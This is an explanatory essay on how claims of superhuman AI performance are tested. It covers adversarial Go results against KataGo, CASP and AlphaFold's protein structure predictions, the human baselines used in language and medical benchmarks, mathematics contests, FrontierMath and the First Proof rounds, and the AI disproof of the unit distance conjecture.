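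The win rates are not a fair comparison with human champions, because no champion has faced such a test. Nobody can play millions of games against an unchanging Lee Sedol to find a sequence that always fools him. Champions also make mistakes, as Kramnik's missed checkmate shows. The kind of mistake is a better basis for comparison. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily teach a novice to defend against the ring. A human who lost to it once would also be on guard in the next game, whereas KataGo makes the same mistake until someone retrains it.

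Sometimes a player can raise their average score only by risking a worse result in some games. Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who worked on Cicero, told Dharna and colleagues that the AI Diplodocus, when playing Germany, built a navy and left its border with France weak. France could have punished this, but most opponents did not, and the strategy scored very well. Zijlstra thinks experienced players would improve their averages by copying it. He still avoids it because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in.

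Which claim matters depends on what people want the system for. Someone who wants one open problem solved can tolerate a system that fails badly on others, since those failures don't invalidate a correct proof. But anyone relying on a system to reject false proofs needs to know its worst-case performance, especially if people can keep submitting false proofs until one is accepted.

For a few games, researchers have proved how well a program would do against even the best possible opponent, without having to play matches. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw, and their program can play that way, so nobody can beat it. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues calculated a strategy for two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, against which even a perfect opponent would gain less than a thousandth of a big blind per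 hand on average. Chess and full-sized Go have too many positions for anyone to do the same with current methods, so a claim that a program is unbeatable at either game rests on its results against the opponents it has faced.

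## Blind prediction trials: protein structure

Researchers judge a program that predicts a protein's shape by comparing its answer with laboratory measurements, not by matching it against an opponent. Proteins carry out most of the tasks in living cells. Each is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and this shape largely determines what the protein does. Around 1960, the biochemist Christian Anfinsen and colleagues found that a purified protein can fold back into its proper shape in salty water, without help from the cell. The order of the amino acids must therefore contain enough information to determine the shape.

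Structure prediction means working out a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids, called its sequence. Cyrus Levinthal estimated in 1969 that a typical protein could in theory take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, far too many to try one by one. Researchers can instead measure the shape, most often by X-ray crystallography, in which they grow a crystal of the protein and work out where its atoms are from how it scatters X-rays. Measuring one structure can take years. By late 2020, according to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), researchers had measured about 170,000 structures but knew the sequences of 180 million proteins.

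### How CASP works

In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress in predicting protein structures, but their methods did not work well in practice. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues suspect in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that some of the successes were "postdiction", meaning that the predictors already knew the structures. In 1994 John Moult of the University of Maryland and others started the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a trial designed to rule this out. It has run every two years since.

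The organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they have measured but not published, or expect to measure soon, and release only the sequences. Groups usually have three weeks to send in a predicted structure. Servers that work without human help have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measurements, knowing each group only by a number. Assessors cannot compete in the part of the trial they judge (CASP, 2026). First Proof, a 2026 trial in which mathematicians set problems they had solved but not yet published, uses a similar design.

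The organisers choose hard cases. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, an analysis of the 2020 round, notes that a randomly chosen new structure would on average be easier to predict than most CASP targets. The organisers also sort the targets by difficulty. The easiest have close relatives whose structures are already public, so a program can copy a relative's structure and adjust it. The hardest have no detectable relative, so success on them is much better evidence that a program can predict something new.

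### How the assessors score a prediction

The main score is the global distance test total score, or GDT_TS. A computer overlays the predicted structure on the measured one and checks how far each amino acid's central carbon atom is from its measured position. Then

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, a little less than the width of a typical atom. If 80% of the amino acids are within 1 ångström, 92% within 2, 98% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is (80 + 92 + 98 + 100) / 4 = 92.5.

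An older measure, the root-mean-square deviation, squares each error before averaging, so one badly placed stretch can dominate the result. Suppose 95 amino acids out of 100 are off by 0.9 ångströms and the other five by 20. The root-mean-square deviation is about 4.6 ångströms, which looks poor, but the GDT_TS is 95.

GDT_TS has limitations too. A prediction that gets 90% of the chain exactly right and the rest wildly wrong scores 90, and so does one that places 70% of the chain within 1 ångström of its correct position, 90% within 2 and all of it within 4. An error of 0.9 ångströms doesn't lower the score. The score also ignores the side chains, the parts of the amino acids that stick out from the backbone and often matter most to drug designers.

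Lupas and colleagues, who helped to assess the 2020 round, say that, roughly, a score of 20 is largely random, 50 means the overall shape is right, and above 80 the details are increasingly right. They put the accuracy of experimental models above 95. Moult says a prediction competes with experiment at a lower score, about 90.

### AlphaFold in 2018 and 2020

Predictions for the hardest targets in the first CASP were essentially random. After the second, in 1996, one assessor joked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed". Progress largely stalled between 2002 and 2016.

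Progress came from comparing related proteins in different species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, the amino acids there probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one favours a matching change in the other. Researchers had tried for years to use these patterns to map which amino acids lie close together, and neural networks eventually made the maps accurate enough to be useful.

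DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018. Its program, AlphaFold, used a network to estimate the distances between pairs of amino acids, then searched for the shape that best fitted those estimates. It finished first, but gave the best prediction for only about a third of the targets. Leading academic groups used similar networks, and together the entrants raised the best scores on the hardest targets from about 40 to over 60.

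AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in 2020, was a much bigger advance. Its developers trained every stage from sequence to final coordinates as one system, so that training could adjust each stage according to its effect on the final shape. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 overall and 87.0 on the hardest targets, and about two-thirds of its predictions scored above 90. In *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the organisers' overview of the round, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) counted only four targets out of 96 on which any other group did better.

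The results were good enough to arouse suspicion. At an online meeting in August 2020, when the assessors knew the entrant only as group 427, one of them, Nick Grishin, said that it was either close to solving the problem or had cheated somehow. Lupas's laboratory could test this with a protein from the outer membrane of a microbe. It had X-ray data on the protein but had failed for almost a decade to turn the data into a structure, so there was no known answer to leak. X-ray detectors record how strong the scattered waves are but not how they line up, and a sufficiently accurate model of the protein can supply the missing information. With group 427's prediction, which later scored about 80, the laboratory solved the structure readily. The next best predictions scored about 55 and had too many local errors to be good templates.

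### Laboratory measurement as the comparator

The other groups in CASP were scientists with their own programs, though some relied heavily on other people's. For the protein from Lupas's laboratory, 12 of the 20 highest-ranked groups submitted the output of a single public server run by the Chinese company Tencent, a few with minor changes. AlphaFold 2's lead over such groups showed that it was the best prediction system. It became famous for the claim that it had come close to the accuracy of laboratory measurement and could do in days what often took experimenters years. This speed is also a large part of the case for calling it superhuman, as Morris and colleagues do.

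Predictions were scored by how closely they matched the measured structures, so a prediction more accurate than the measurement would lose marks for the difference. Researchers needed other evidence to find such cases. Daniel Rigden, an assessor, examined 105 amino acids from seven targets, in regions where the best predictions differed from the measured structures. He found that 64 were close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal, which had probably pushed them out of their natural position. For another target, the best prediction fitted the raw laboratory data better than the laboratory's own structure did. One group of experimenters used a prediction to correct an error in their own structure.

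These cases are better evidence than the threshold of 90 that AlphaFold 2 had reached experimental accuracy. Kryshtafovych and colleagues infer that threshold from earlier rounds, in which scores on the easiest targets levelled off at about 90. But weaknesses in the older programs could have caused the levelling off, and in 2020 the best predictions for the easiest targets reached about 95.

Lupas and colleagues suspected that the problem had been too hard for the human mind, and wrote that people would have to get used to machines with "capabilities beyond our biological range". CASP supports this suspicion only indirectly. It shows that several decades of work by specialists had not produced a method as accurate as AlphaFold 2, but people designed AlphaFold 2 and measured the structures it learned from.

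### The dispute over "solved"

CASP's organisers announced the results on 30 November 2020 in a press release, *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020). Andriy Kryshtafovych said in the release that the problem had been "largely solved for single proteins". According to a note, the targets did not include complexes, in which several proteins work together. DeepMind's headline used the broader phrase "a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology", though its article listed complexes among the open questions. Biologists argued over the word "solved" for the next two years.

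In February 2022 critics wrote in *Science* that even the best predictions were only about as accurate as structures measured at a resolution of 4 ångströms, which is too coarse for designing drugs. Helliwell answered in *The protein folding problem is solved. But the debate continues* with a test on a sheep liver enzyme he had studied for his doctorate in the 1970s. He took AlphaFold 2's prediction for the human version and adjusted it to fit 2-ångström X-ray data on the sheep enzyme. The final mismatch between model and data was 21%, which is typical of a good structure at that resolution. Helliwell estimated that the prediction would have saved him about a year.

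This shows that the prediction was an excellent starting point, but the adjustment removed some of its errors, so it does not show that the raw prediction was as accurate. The test was also not blind, because researchers had published the sheep structure in 1995 and DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on public structures. The 2020 trial provides better evidence because its answers were secret. Experimenters used predictions from that round to solve three difficult crystal structures, and a follow-up study found that at least one submitted model was good enough to solve the structure for all but two of the targets it tested.

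If a third of the predictions fell short of experimental accuracy, users also needed to know which ones. AlphaFold 2 estimates its own error at each point in the protein chain, and in 2020 those estimates scored 0.91 out of 1 for accuracy. By contrast, KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning gave almost no warning before it lost a ring of stones.

A different objection was that predicting a protein's shape does not explain how the protein reaches it. In *Protein folds vs. protein folding*, Chen, Hassan and colleagues (2022) compare AlphaFold to someone who skips to the last scene of a film and learns how it ends but not why. They want a theory that derives the structure from physics and chemistry, and they expect it to lead to further discoveries, as Newton's laws did after Kepler described the planets' orbits. Folding@home, a project that simulates how proteins move, makes much the same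 distinction in *Protein folding and related problems remain unsolved despite AlphaFold’s advance*.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues had already answered part of this. An old argument was that a protein has so many possible shapes that it must follow a specific path to the right one, so a solution would have to include the path. They reply that a protein's energy falls steadily as it folds, which is enough to guide it, and that scientists have designed many working proteins without designing a path for any of them. This is a good argument that prediction doesn't require knowing the path, but it doesn't identify the path.

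Another complaint was that AlphaFold 2 relies on the sequences of related proteins, which a real protein folds without. At CASP in 2016 and 2018, scores on the hardest targets dropped sharply when few related sequences were available. In 2020 they did not, although DeepMind's own larger test found that accuracy still fell when fewer than about 30 were available.

### Later rounds

Critics also noted that the 2020 result left out complexes, proteins that change shape, proteins with no fixed shape, and the small molecules that bind to proteins. Later rounds of CASP tested most of these. In 2022 entrants applied the new methods to complexes, and accuracy rose enormously. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that progress mostly stalled in 2024. The assessors' report on single proteins, *CASP16 protein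 monomer structure prediction assessment*, found that the entrants had been able to predict every target's overall shape. The report on complexes, *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, calls predicting them "an unsolved challenge".

| What entrants had to predict in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | About as close to the measurements as experimental error allows |
| Protein complexes | Leading groups got slightly more than half the targets to high accuracy |
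| Small molecules bound to proteins | About half of AlphaFold 3's predictions were good enough for a chemist, and predictions of binding strength were poor |
| RNA, a relative of DNA | Poor unless a similar structure was already public, with AI no better than older methods |
| Molecules with several distinct shapes | High accuracy on one of ten targets |

These failures fit how the programs work. An antibody and the virus protein it attaches to have not evolved together over millions of years, so there are few matching mutations to show where they touch. In 2024 the predictions for three of eight such complexes were poor. For RNA, the likely cause is a shortage of measured structures to learn from.

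The 2024 round also showed that the best systems now needed little human help. AlphaFold 2 competed in 2020 as an expert group, so its staff had three weeks for each target and could intervene. For most of CASP's history, expert groups did better than automatic servers, but in 2024 the best entrant on individual proteins was a server.

For 2026 the organisers chose categories in which AI still did badly, such as antibody complexes and RNA. *CASP17 in numbers* lists 269 registered groups, including 74 servers. The results came out at a conference in Rome at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin took several first places, including for single proteins and antibody complexes. Its system runs several prediction programs side by side and picks the best answer. A first place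 shows that the team beat the other entrants, but not how close its predictions came to the measured structures, so it doesn't settle whether antibody complexes are still a weak point.

### Why agreement came quickly

Within months, specialists accepted that AlphaFold 2's predictions for single proteins were accurate. By May 2021, Lupas and colleagues described a consensus that structure prediction had been solved for single protein chains. Agard, Bowman and colleagues agreed in *Solution of the protein structure prediction problem at last* (2022). In 2024, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind received half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein structure prediction, and David Baker received the other half for designing new proteins by computer. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, a review of smell and taste receptors, credits Hassabis and Jumper's achievement to AlphaFold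 2.

Experts could judge the result quickly partly because the test already existed. The score was about twenty years old, and the community had used it to judge many rounds of failure. DeepMind's rivals had entered the same trial and lost. Experts also didn't need to understand the program to score its predictions. DeepMind caused a controversy by at first disclosing less about its method than CASP expects of speakers at its conference, but the predictions were already public and anyone could compare them with the measured structures. DeepMind published the method and code in 2021, and by then Baker's group had reported similar accuracy with its own program.

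Laboratory measurements were needed because other ways of judging a prediction were unreliable. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, CASP's participants predicted structures for ten of the virus's proteins that nobody had yet measured. They also ran dozens of programs designed to pick the most accurate predictions, but the programs disagreed. When laboratories later measured two of the proteins, AlphaFold's predictions were by far the best. Only one program had ranked an AlphaFold prediction first, and for only one protein.

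A trial like this depends on independent judges, and their independence has become harder to guarantee. According to a forum post by boboviz, Moult told the news site STAT in 2025 that Google DeepMind would fund CASP for about a year. Jumper now sits on CASP's scientific advisory board. Both developments came after the 2020 result, so neither casts doubt on it. The hidden names and public data also limit what a biased assessor could do.

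The remaining disagreement is mostly about what the protein folding problem is. Chen and colleagues accept that AI can predict structures "at or near atomic resolution", so they don't dispute the scores. For them the problem is to explain how physics and chemistry produce the shape, while for the organisers it is to calculate the shape from the sequence. Lupas and colleagues regard the demand for understanding as a matter of semantics, but they too say that a full solution would cover how a protein folds, moves and recognises its partners. Better CASP scores can show progress on movement and partner recognition, but they can't resolve the objection of Chen and colleagues, who would still want an explanation from a program that predicted every structure perfectly.

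## Graded problem sets and human baselines

CASP's assessors could compare each prediction with a laboratory measurement. Most tests of AI instead use a list of questions and an answer key. To claim that a system is superhuman, a developer compares its score with a human baseline. The human score may be too low because the people were rushed, poorly paid or working outside their field. The AI system's score may be too high because the questions were in its training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Mistakes in the answer key can distort both scores.

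### Language tests

Researchers who study language understanding ran into these problems early. SuperGLUE, published in 2019, is a set of eight tasks, such as answering a yes-or-no question about a paragraph. Its human baseline was 89.8 out of 100. In January 2021 programs from Microsoft and Google scored 90.3 and 90.2, and Microsoft announced that its model had surpassed human performance.

In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues examined claims that programs had outperformed people on tests of natural language understanding (NLU). They found that the human participants had often answered only a small sample of the questions, while the programs answered all of them. Participants' pay varied widely, and some test designers did not report it or say much about who the participants were. The answer keys also contained errors.

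Those errors can favour a program over a person. If 6% of the answers in a key are wrong, a person who gets every question right scores 94%. A program trained on examples from the same annotators may learn their habitual mistakes, repeat them and score higher.

The reading test SQuAD had a subtler flaw in how its designers estimated human performance, which was by checking one person's answer against other people's answers to the same question. If one person marked "monsoon trough" and the others marked "movement of the monsoon trough", the strict version of the score counted the first answer as wrong. People scored 82.3% on that version, and programs from Alibaba and Microsoft passed that score in January 2018. Much of the remaining 17.7% was disagreement about how much of a phrase to mark, so a program could overtake people without reading any better than they did.

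The current standard for reporting a human baseline comes from Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. Their checklist includes how researchers recruited participants, what training, pay, time and tools the participants had, and how uncertain the result is. They applied it to 115 published baselines and concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims of superhuman performance.

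### Doctors and a reasoning model

In December 2024 Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues posted the preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. They gave OpenAI's o1-preview model five kinds of written medical task and compared it mainly with doctors who had worked on the same cases in earlier studies. In one experiment, on 20 teaching cases, graders marked how well each write-up set out its reasoning. The model got full marks on 78 of 80 write-ups, and senior doctors on 28 of 80. In another experiment, on managing patients' care, the model's median score was 86%, against 34% for doctors using their ordinary reference sources.

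The second gap is very large, but it comes from only five cases. The preprint also reported that o1-preview was no better than the older GPT-4 at estimating how likely a disease was before and after a test result. The experiments therefore did not fully support the title.

*Science* published the study in April 2026 under a title without the word "superhuman". The published version included a harder test, on the records of 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. From the information available when a patient first arrived, the model gave the right diagnosis or one very close to it in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two senior doctors. Other doctors scored the answers without knowing which came from the AI. The model's 12-point lead over the better doctor is suggestive but not conclusive, because its standard error would be about 8 points if the two sets of answers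 were independent samples.

The emergency physician Kristen Panthagani objected to the comparison because the two doctors practised internal medicine, not emergency medicine. She added that an emergency doctor's first aim is to find out whether the patient has something that could kill them, not to guess the final diagnosis. The results support a much narrower claim than the preprint's title, namely that the model did better than these two doctors at naming a diagnosis from written notes.

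### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad has an unusually good human baseline. Hundreds of the world's best school-age mathematicians spend years preparing for it, and all attempt the same six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for a gold medal. The Olympiad's own coordinators marked Google DeepMind's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. Of the 630 human contestants, 26 scored higher, including five with perfect scores.

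A year later the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores. Since the maximum score is 42, the marks cannot show whether the systems are better than those seven students.

Many mathematicians accepted the scores but thought they were weak evidence of research ability. Contest problems use a narrow range of school-level techniques, and contestants know that a short solution exists. A researcher often doesn't know whether a statement is true, or whether existing methods are enough to prove it. *First Proof* (2026), in which eleven mathematicians proposed a different kind of test, calls contest mathematics "an artificial domain" that does not reflect how researchers work.

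### FrontierMath

Epoch AI designed FrontierMath to be harder than a contest and less exposed to contamination. The questions run from undergraduate to research level, and most have never been public. Each has a definite answer, such as a number, that a computer can check. According to Scientific American, the best of the first models Epoch AI tested solved less than 2% of the questions.

In Epoch AI's 2025 contest for humans, about forty participants in eight teams of four or five had four and a half hours to answer 23 questions. They could search the internet and write code, but not use generative AI. Everyone received at least $150, and the winning team received $1,000. The organisers dropped one further question because its author turned out to be a contestant.

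OpenAI's o4-mini model solved five of the 23 questions, or 22%. That was about half a question more than the average team, which solved 19%. But the model did worse than the teams combined. Counting every question that at least one team solved, they solved eight, or about 35%, including all five that the model solved.

Both comparisons are flawed. Combining the teams gives people eight attempts at each question and the model one. Averaging them understates what a well-staffed team could do, because no team had experts in all four advanced subjects. Epoch AI estimated that a fair human score for this contest would be 20–30%. The model took 5 to 20 minutes a problem, while participants who answered a survey spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, and people might have gained more than the model from extra time. However, the choice of questions favoured the humans, because Epoch AI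 picked ones that needed less background knowledge or suited the participants' own fields.

The contest also had a larger share of research-level questions than the full benchmark. Epoch AI tried to correct for this by reweighting the scores, which raised the human range to between 30% and 52%. The same correction implied that o4-mini would score 37% on the full benchmark, but it had actually scored 19%, so the human range may be just as far off.

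FrontierMath also faced doubts about contamination, because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to many of its questions. Epoch AI did not disclose the funding until December 2024, and some of the mathematicians who wrote questions had not known about it. For the hardest level, Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs. It solved five of the 20 withheld problems (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI had (11%), the opposite of what a leak would produce. The model solved six problems (13%) in each run, and counting every problem solved in either run raised its score to 17%.

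Scores have since risen almost to the maximum. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the first three tiers and 88% on Tier 4 of a corrected version of the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a Tier 4 score of 98% for the model of that name. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported that by 12 September AI systems had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, and that Epoch AI considered the tier saturated, meaning too easy to tell the best systems apart.

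A score of 87% is far above even the most generous estimate of what the human teams could do in an afternoon. No such comparison exists for Tier 4, because the 2025 contest had no Tier 4 questions. Every FrontierMath question has an author who knows the answer, so a system can outscore individuals and teams but not mathematicians as a group, who score 100% by construction. Testing whether a system can beat the whole profession would require problems nobody has solved. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on a set of 68 such problems.

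### First Proof: the February round

A FrontierMath answer can be right even if the reasoning behind it is wrong, but mathematicians need proofs. First Proof therefore uses questions that arose in mathematicians' own research and whose proofs they had not yet published. A model could not have memorised the proofs, and nobody had designed the questions to suit a computer or a contest.

The project tests only one stage of research, which is proving or disproving a statement after somebody has chosen the question and stated it precisely. The organisers say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can come up with interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

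In February 2026 mathematicians published ten lemmas, intermediate results from papers they had not yet released, and gave anyone a week to prove them. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten, and five of its proofs appeared to be correct, though the company had at first believed a sixth was too. According to Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Google DeepMind's Aletheia system seemed to solve six, though experts disagreed about one. Together the two systems solved as many as eight problems at least partly. In the organisers' own tests the best public models had solved two, and amateurs and professionals solved one more in a week of effort.

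Nobody formally graded these proofs. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, later put the total at between six and eight. The organisers also couldn't check how much human help the systems had received, though Google said that Aletheia had none. The gap between the companies and everyone else could therefore have come from better models, better software around the models, or undisclosed human help.

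### The June round

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, in which the organisers ran the systems themselves. Mathematicians submitted problems with proofs of at most eight pages, and before the test began they wrote down what was new in each proof and how hard it had been to find. They promised not to work for AI companies during the project. They also tried the problems on several public models, using a service that did not store the questions. Two problems were dropped because their answers followed quickly from existing papers, and the models solved none of the other ten. Because of this filter, scores on the final set probably understate how often AI can prove a typical research lemma.

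The four systems that took part were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and have it check and revise its work. The harnesses were ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University; Moonshot, from the University of California, Los Angeles; and Momus, from Princeton. Each system had 24 hours for all ten problems, with no human input after the start.

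Thirty specialists then graded the proofs, most of them during a two-day meeting at Harvard. They knew each system only by a random animal name, and at least two specialists read each proof. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error counted as minor if the referee thought a specialist could be trusted to fix it without anyone checking the correction.

The referees passed ProofCouncil's answers to six of the ten problems, ChatGPT's and Moonshot's to five each, and Momus's to one, in a run damaged by technical faults. For seven of the problems, at least one system's answer passed. The scores depend partly on what the referees counted as a pass, and Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best system "six or seven". ProofCouncil also lost one problem to server errors at OpenAI, and the organisers think it plausible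 that the system would otherwise have solved it.

Some of the proofs were impressive. On a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation, ProofCouncil found a new argument and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the one in the human proof. Others failed in ways that would be strange in a person. When asked to prove a statement by the geometer Larry Guth, ChatGPT cited an equivalent theorem from one of Guth's earlier papers, but that paper contains no such theorem.

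The round also showed how hard it is to exclude contamination completely. Richard Schwartz had published a proof of a famous conjecture about paper Möbius strips in 2025, and he set a variant to which the published result did not directly apply. Three systems solved it by adapting Schwartz's proof. ProofCouncil and Moonshot reused the labels from his paper without citing it. The systems did mathematical work in recognising that the old proof was relevant and adapting it, but they did not have to discover its central idea.

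### What seven out of ten means

Ten problems are too few to measure a solve rate precisely. Suppose the four systems together would solve some fixed share of all problems of this kind, and that these ten are a random sample. If they solve a share p of n problems, a standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

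At 95% confidence (z = 1.96), with p = 0.7 and n = 10, the interval runs from about 40% to 89%. As a check on the lower end, a system with a true success rate of 40% would solve seven or more problems out of ten about one time in 18.

The figure of seven is also a pooled score, and pooling can only raise a score. If several systems solve problems independently at rates p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that at least one of them solves a given problem is

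1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

At the June rates of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, four independent systems would have a 0.91 chance of solving a given problem at least once, so they would have solved about nine problems between them. They solved seven because they tended to fail on the same ones. The three best systems were all built mainly on the same OpenAI model. Someone who could afford only one system would have had at most six solutions and needed an expert to tell them from the failures.

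### Who the humans were

No group of people took the test in the June round. Each problem came with a proof by specialists who had chosen to work on it, so the human score of ten out of ten was perfect by construction, as it is on FrontierMath. *Nature* nevertheless headlined its report on the round *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026).

A real baseline would come from giving all ten problems to other mathematicians for 24 hours. One person would probably do badly, because the problems range from computability theory to von Neumann algebras and few people know both. ChatGPT, which solved five problems at a total cost of $117, may already have been superhuman by that standard. A team with a specialist in each field would do much better than one person. Nobody has run either comparison.

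The closest thing to human data is what the authors said about their own effort.

| Problem | Time the authors reported | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| Computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| Metric geometry (Guth) | Two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| Random heat equation | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| Lattice theory | Four to five months | 2 of 3 |

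These times come only from people who succeeded, so they don't show how many others would have failed. They also fit the AI results poorly. Two of the four systems proved the lattice result, which had taken two mathematicians months, but none solved Guth's problem. Williams told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything already in the literature, but were not clearly harder. If Williams is right, the time a problem takes a human expert is an unreliable guide to whether an AI system can solve it.

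### The October round

The third round used problems with proofs of up to 12 pages, and thirty referees graded the answers at Carnegie Mellon University. They took marks off for wrong answers, so a system could do better by leaving a problem blank. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scores of all five systems.

| System | Main model | Problems solved |
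|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. Siege, which Anthropic supplied, left five problems blank. MerLean did worse than the plain model it was built on, so a harness does not always help. First Proof (2026) reports that the cost of running OpenAI's model on all ten problems dropped from $117 in June to $36. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

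First Proof says that ProofCouncil solved two more problems in October than in June, which implies a June score of seven, but the published verdicts add up to six. Either way, ten problems a round are too few to show how much it improved. The 95% interval is 31% to 83% for six out of ten and 60% to 98% for nine out of ten. The case for a real improvement is stronger when combined with results from FrontierMath, where the best Tier 4 score rose from 88% in June to 98% by September on a largely fixed set of questions.

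## Open problems solved by AI in 2026

Nobody knows the solution to an open problem in advance, so a system that solves one has found something its examiners didn't know. Every human who tried the problem failed, which allows a comparison with human performance without recruiting and paying a test group.

An AI's solution to an open problem is stronger evidence that it surpasses mathematicians if they had tried hard to solve the problem, but how hard they tried is usually unknown. Mathematicians publish their successes and seldom record how long they spent on failed attempts. A problem can stay open for decades because hundreds of experts failed to solve it, or because hardly anyone tried.

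Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester maintains an online list of the problems that Paul Erdős posed. Quanta Magazine (2026) counted 111 whose status changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, though for some of these, someone had only rediscovered a solution that was years old. Early AI successes on the list were often rediscoveries too. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (May 2026), Gowers recalled that it was at first possible to laugh them off, because many "solutions" were already in the literature or followed easily from known results. Colleagues had told Gowers that by then models had a good chance of spotting any easy argument that people had missed.

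### The human record on unit distances

Human attempts on the unit distance conjecture are much better documented. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians explain OpenAI's proof and comment on it individually. Noga Alon thinks it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982 and later raised the prize to $500. In April 2026 Bloom put the conjecture on a list of the ten best Erdős problems, partly to answer people who had concluded from AI's early successes that all Erdős problems were trivial. OpenAI announced its disproof a month later.

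Even here, few people had tried to disprove the conjecture, which was the approach that succeeded. Erdős believed the conjecture was true, and Bloom thinks most of the effort went into proving it. Gowers had thought about the problem a little but never considered trying to disprove it. Jacob Tsimerman looked for a counterexample and thought of the kind of construction that eventually worked, but found it too daunting to pursue.

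Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if someone had gathered the same experts a month earlier and asked them to find a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the AI's. Wood adds that nobody had any particular reason to gather them. If Wood is right, the model did better than mathematicians had done, but the right team might have matched it if asked the right question.

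### How the disproof works

The problem asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with unit spacing, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance, so there are about two pairs per point. Erdős found in 1946 that shrinking the grid until a longer distance between its points becomes one unit can produce more pairs.

A step of 1 across and 8 up has length √65, because 1² + 8² = 65, and so does a step of 4 across and 7 up. With reflections and swaps, there are 16 such steps, or about eight pairs per point. For √1105 there are 32 steps. The numbers factor as 65 = 5 × 13 and 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17, and each new prime factor that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number of steps.

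Each doubling needs a larger grid, because the next prime is bigger and makes the steps longer. Erdős's grids give about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The part of the exponent above 1 shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that it must do so for every arrangement of points. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is about n^(4/3).

OpenAI's model changed the number system behind the grid. In the grid, the point a across and b up is the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The prime 5 splits in this system into the factors 2 + i and 2 − i. Dividing the first by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which is exactly one unit from zero, so it is a step of the right length. For each prime that splits, either factor can go on top, so using several primes multiplies the number of possible steps.

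The model used an infinite sequence of larger and larger number systems, built by adding the roots of increasingly complicated equations to the ordinary fractions. In these systems a small prime can split into many more factors. Will Sawin's simplified version needs only one prime, such as 101. With that prime fixed, the number of unit steps grows exponentially with the size of the system.

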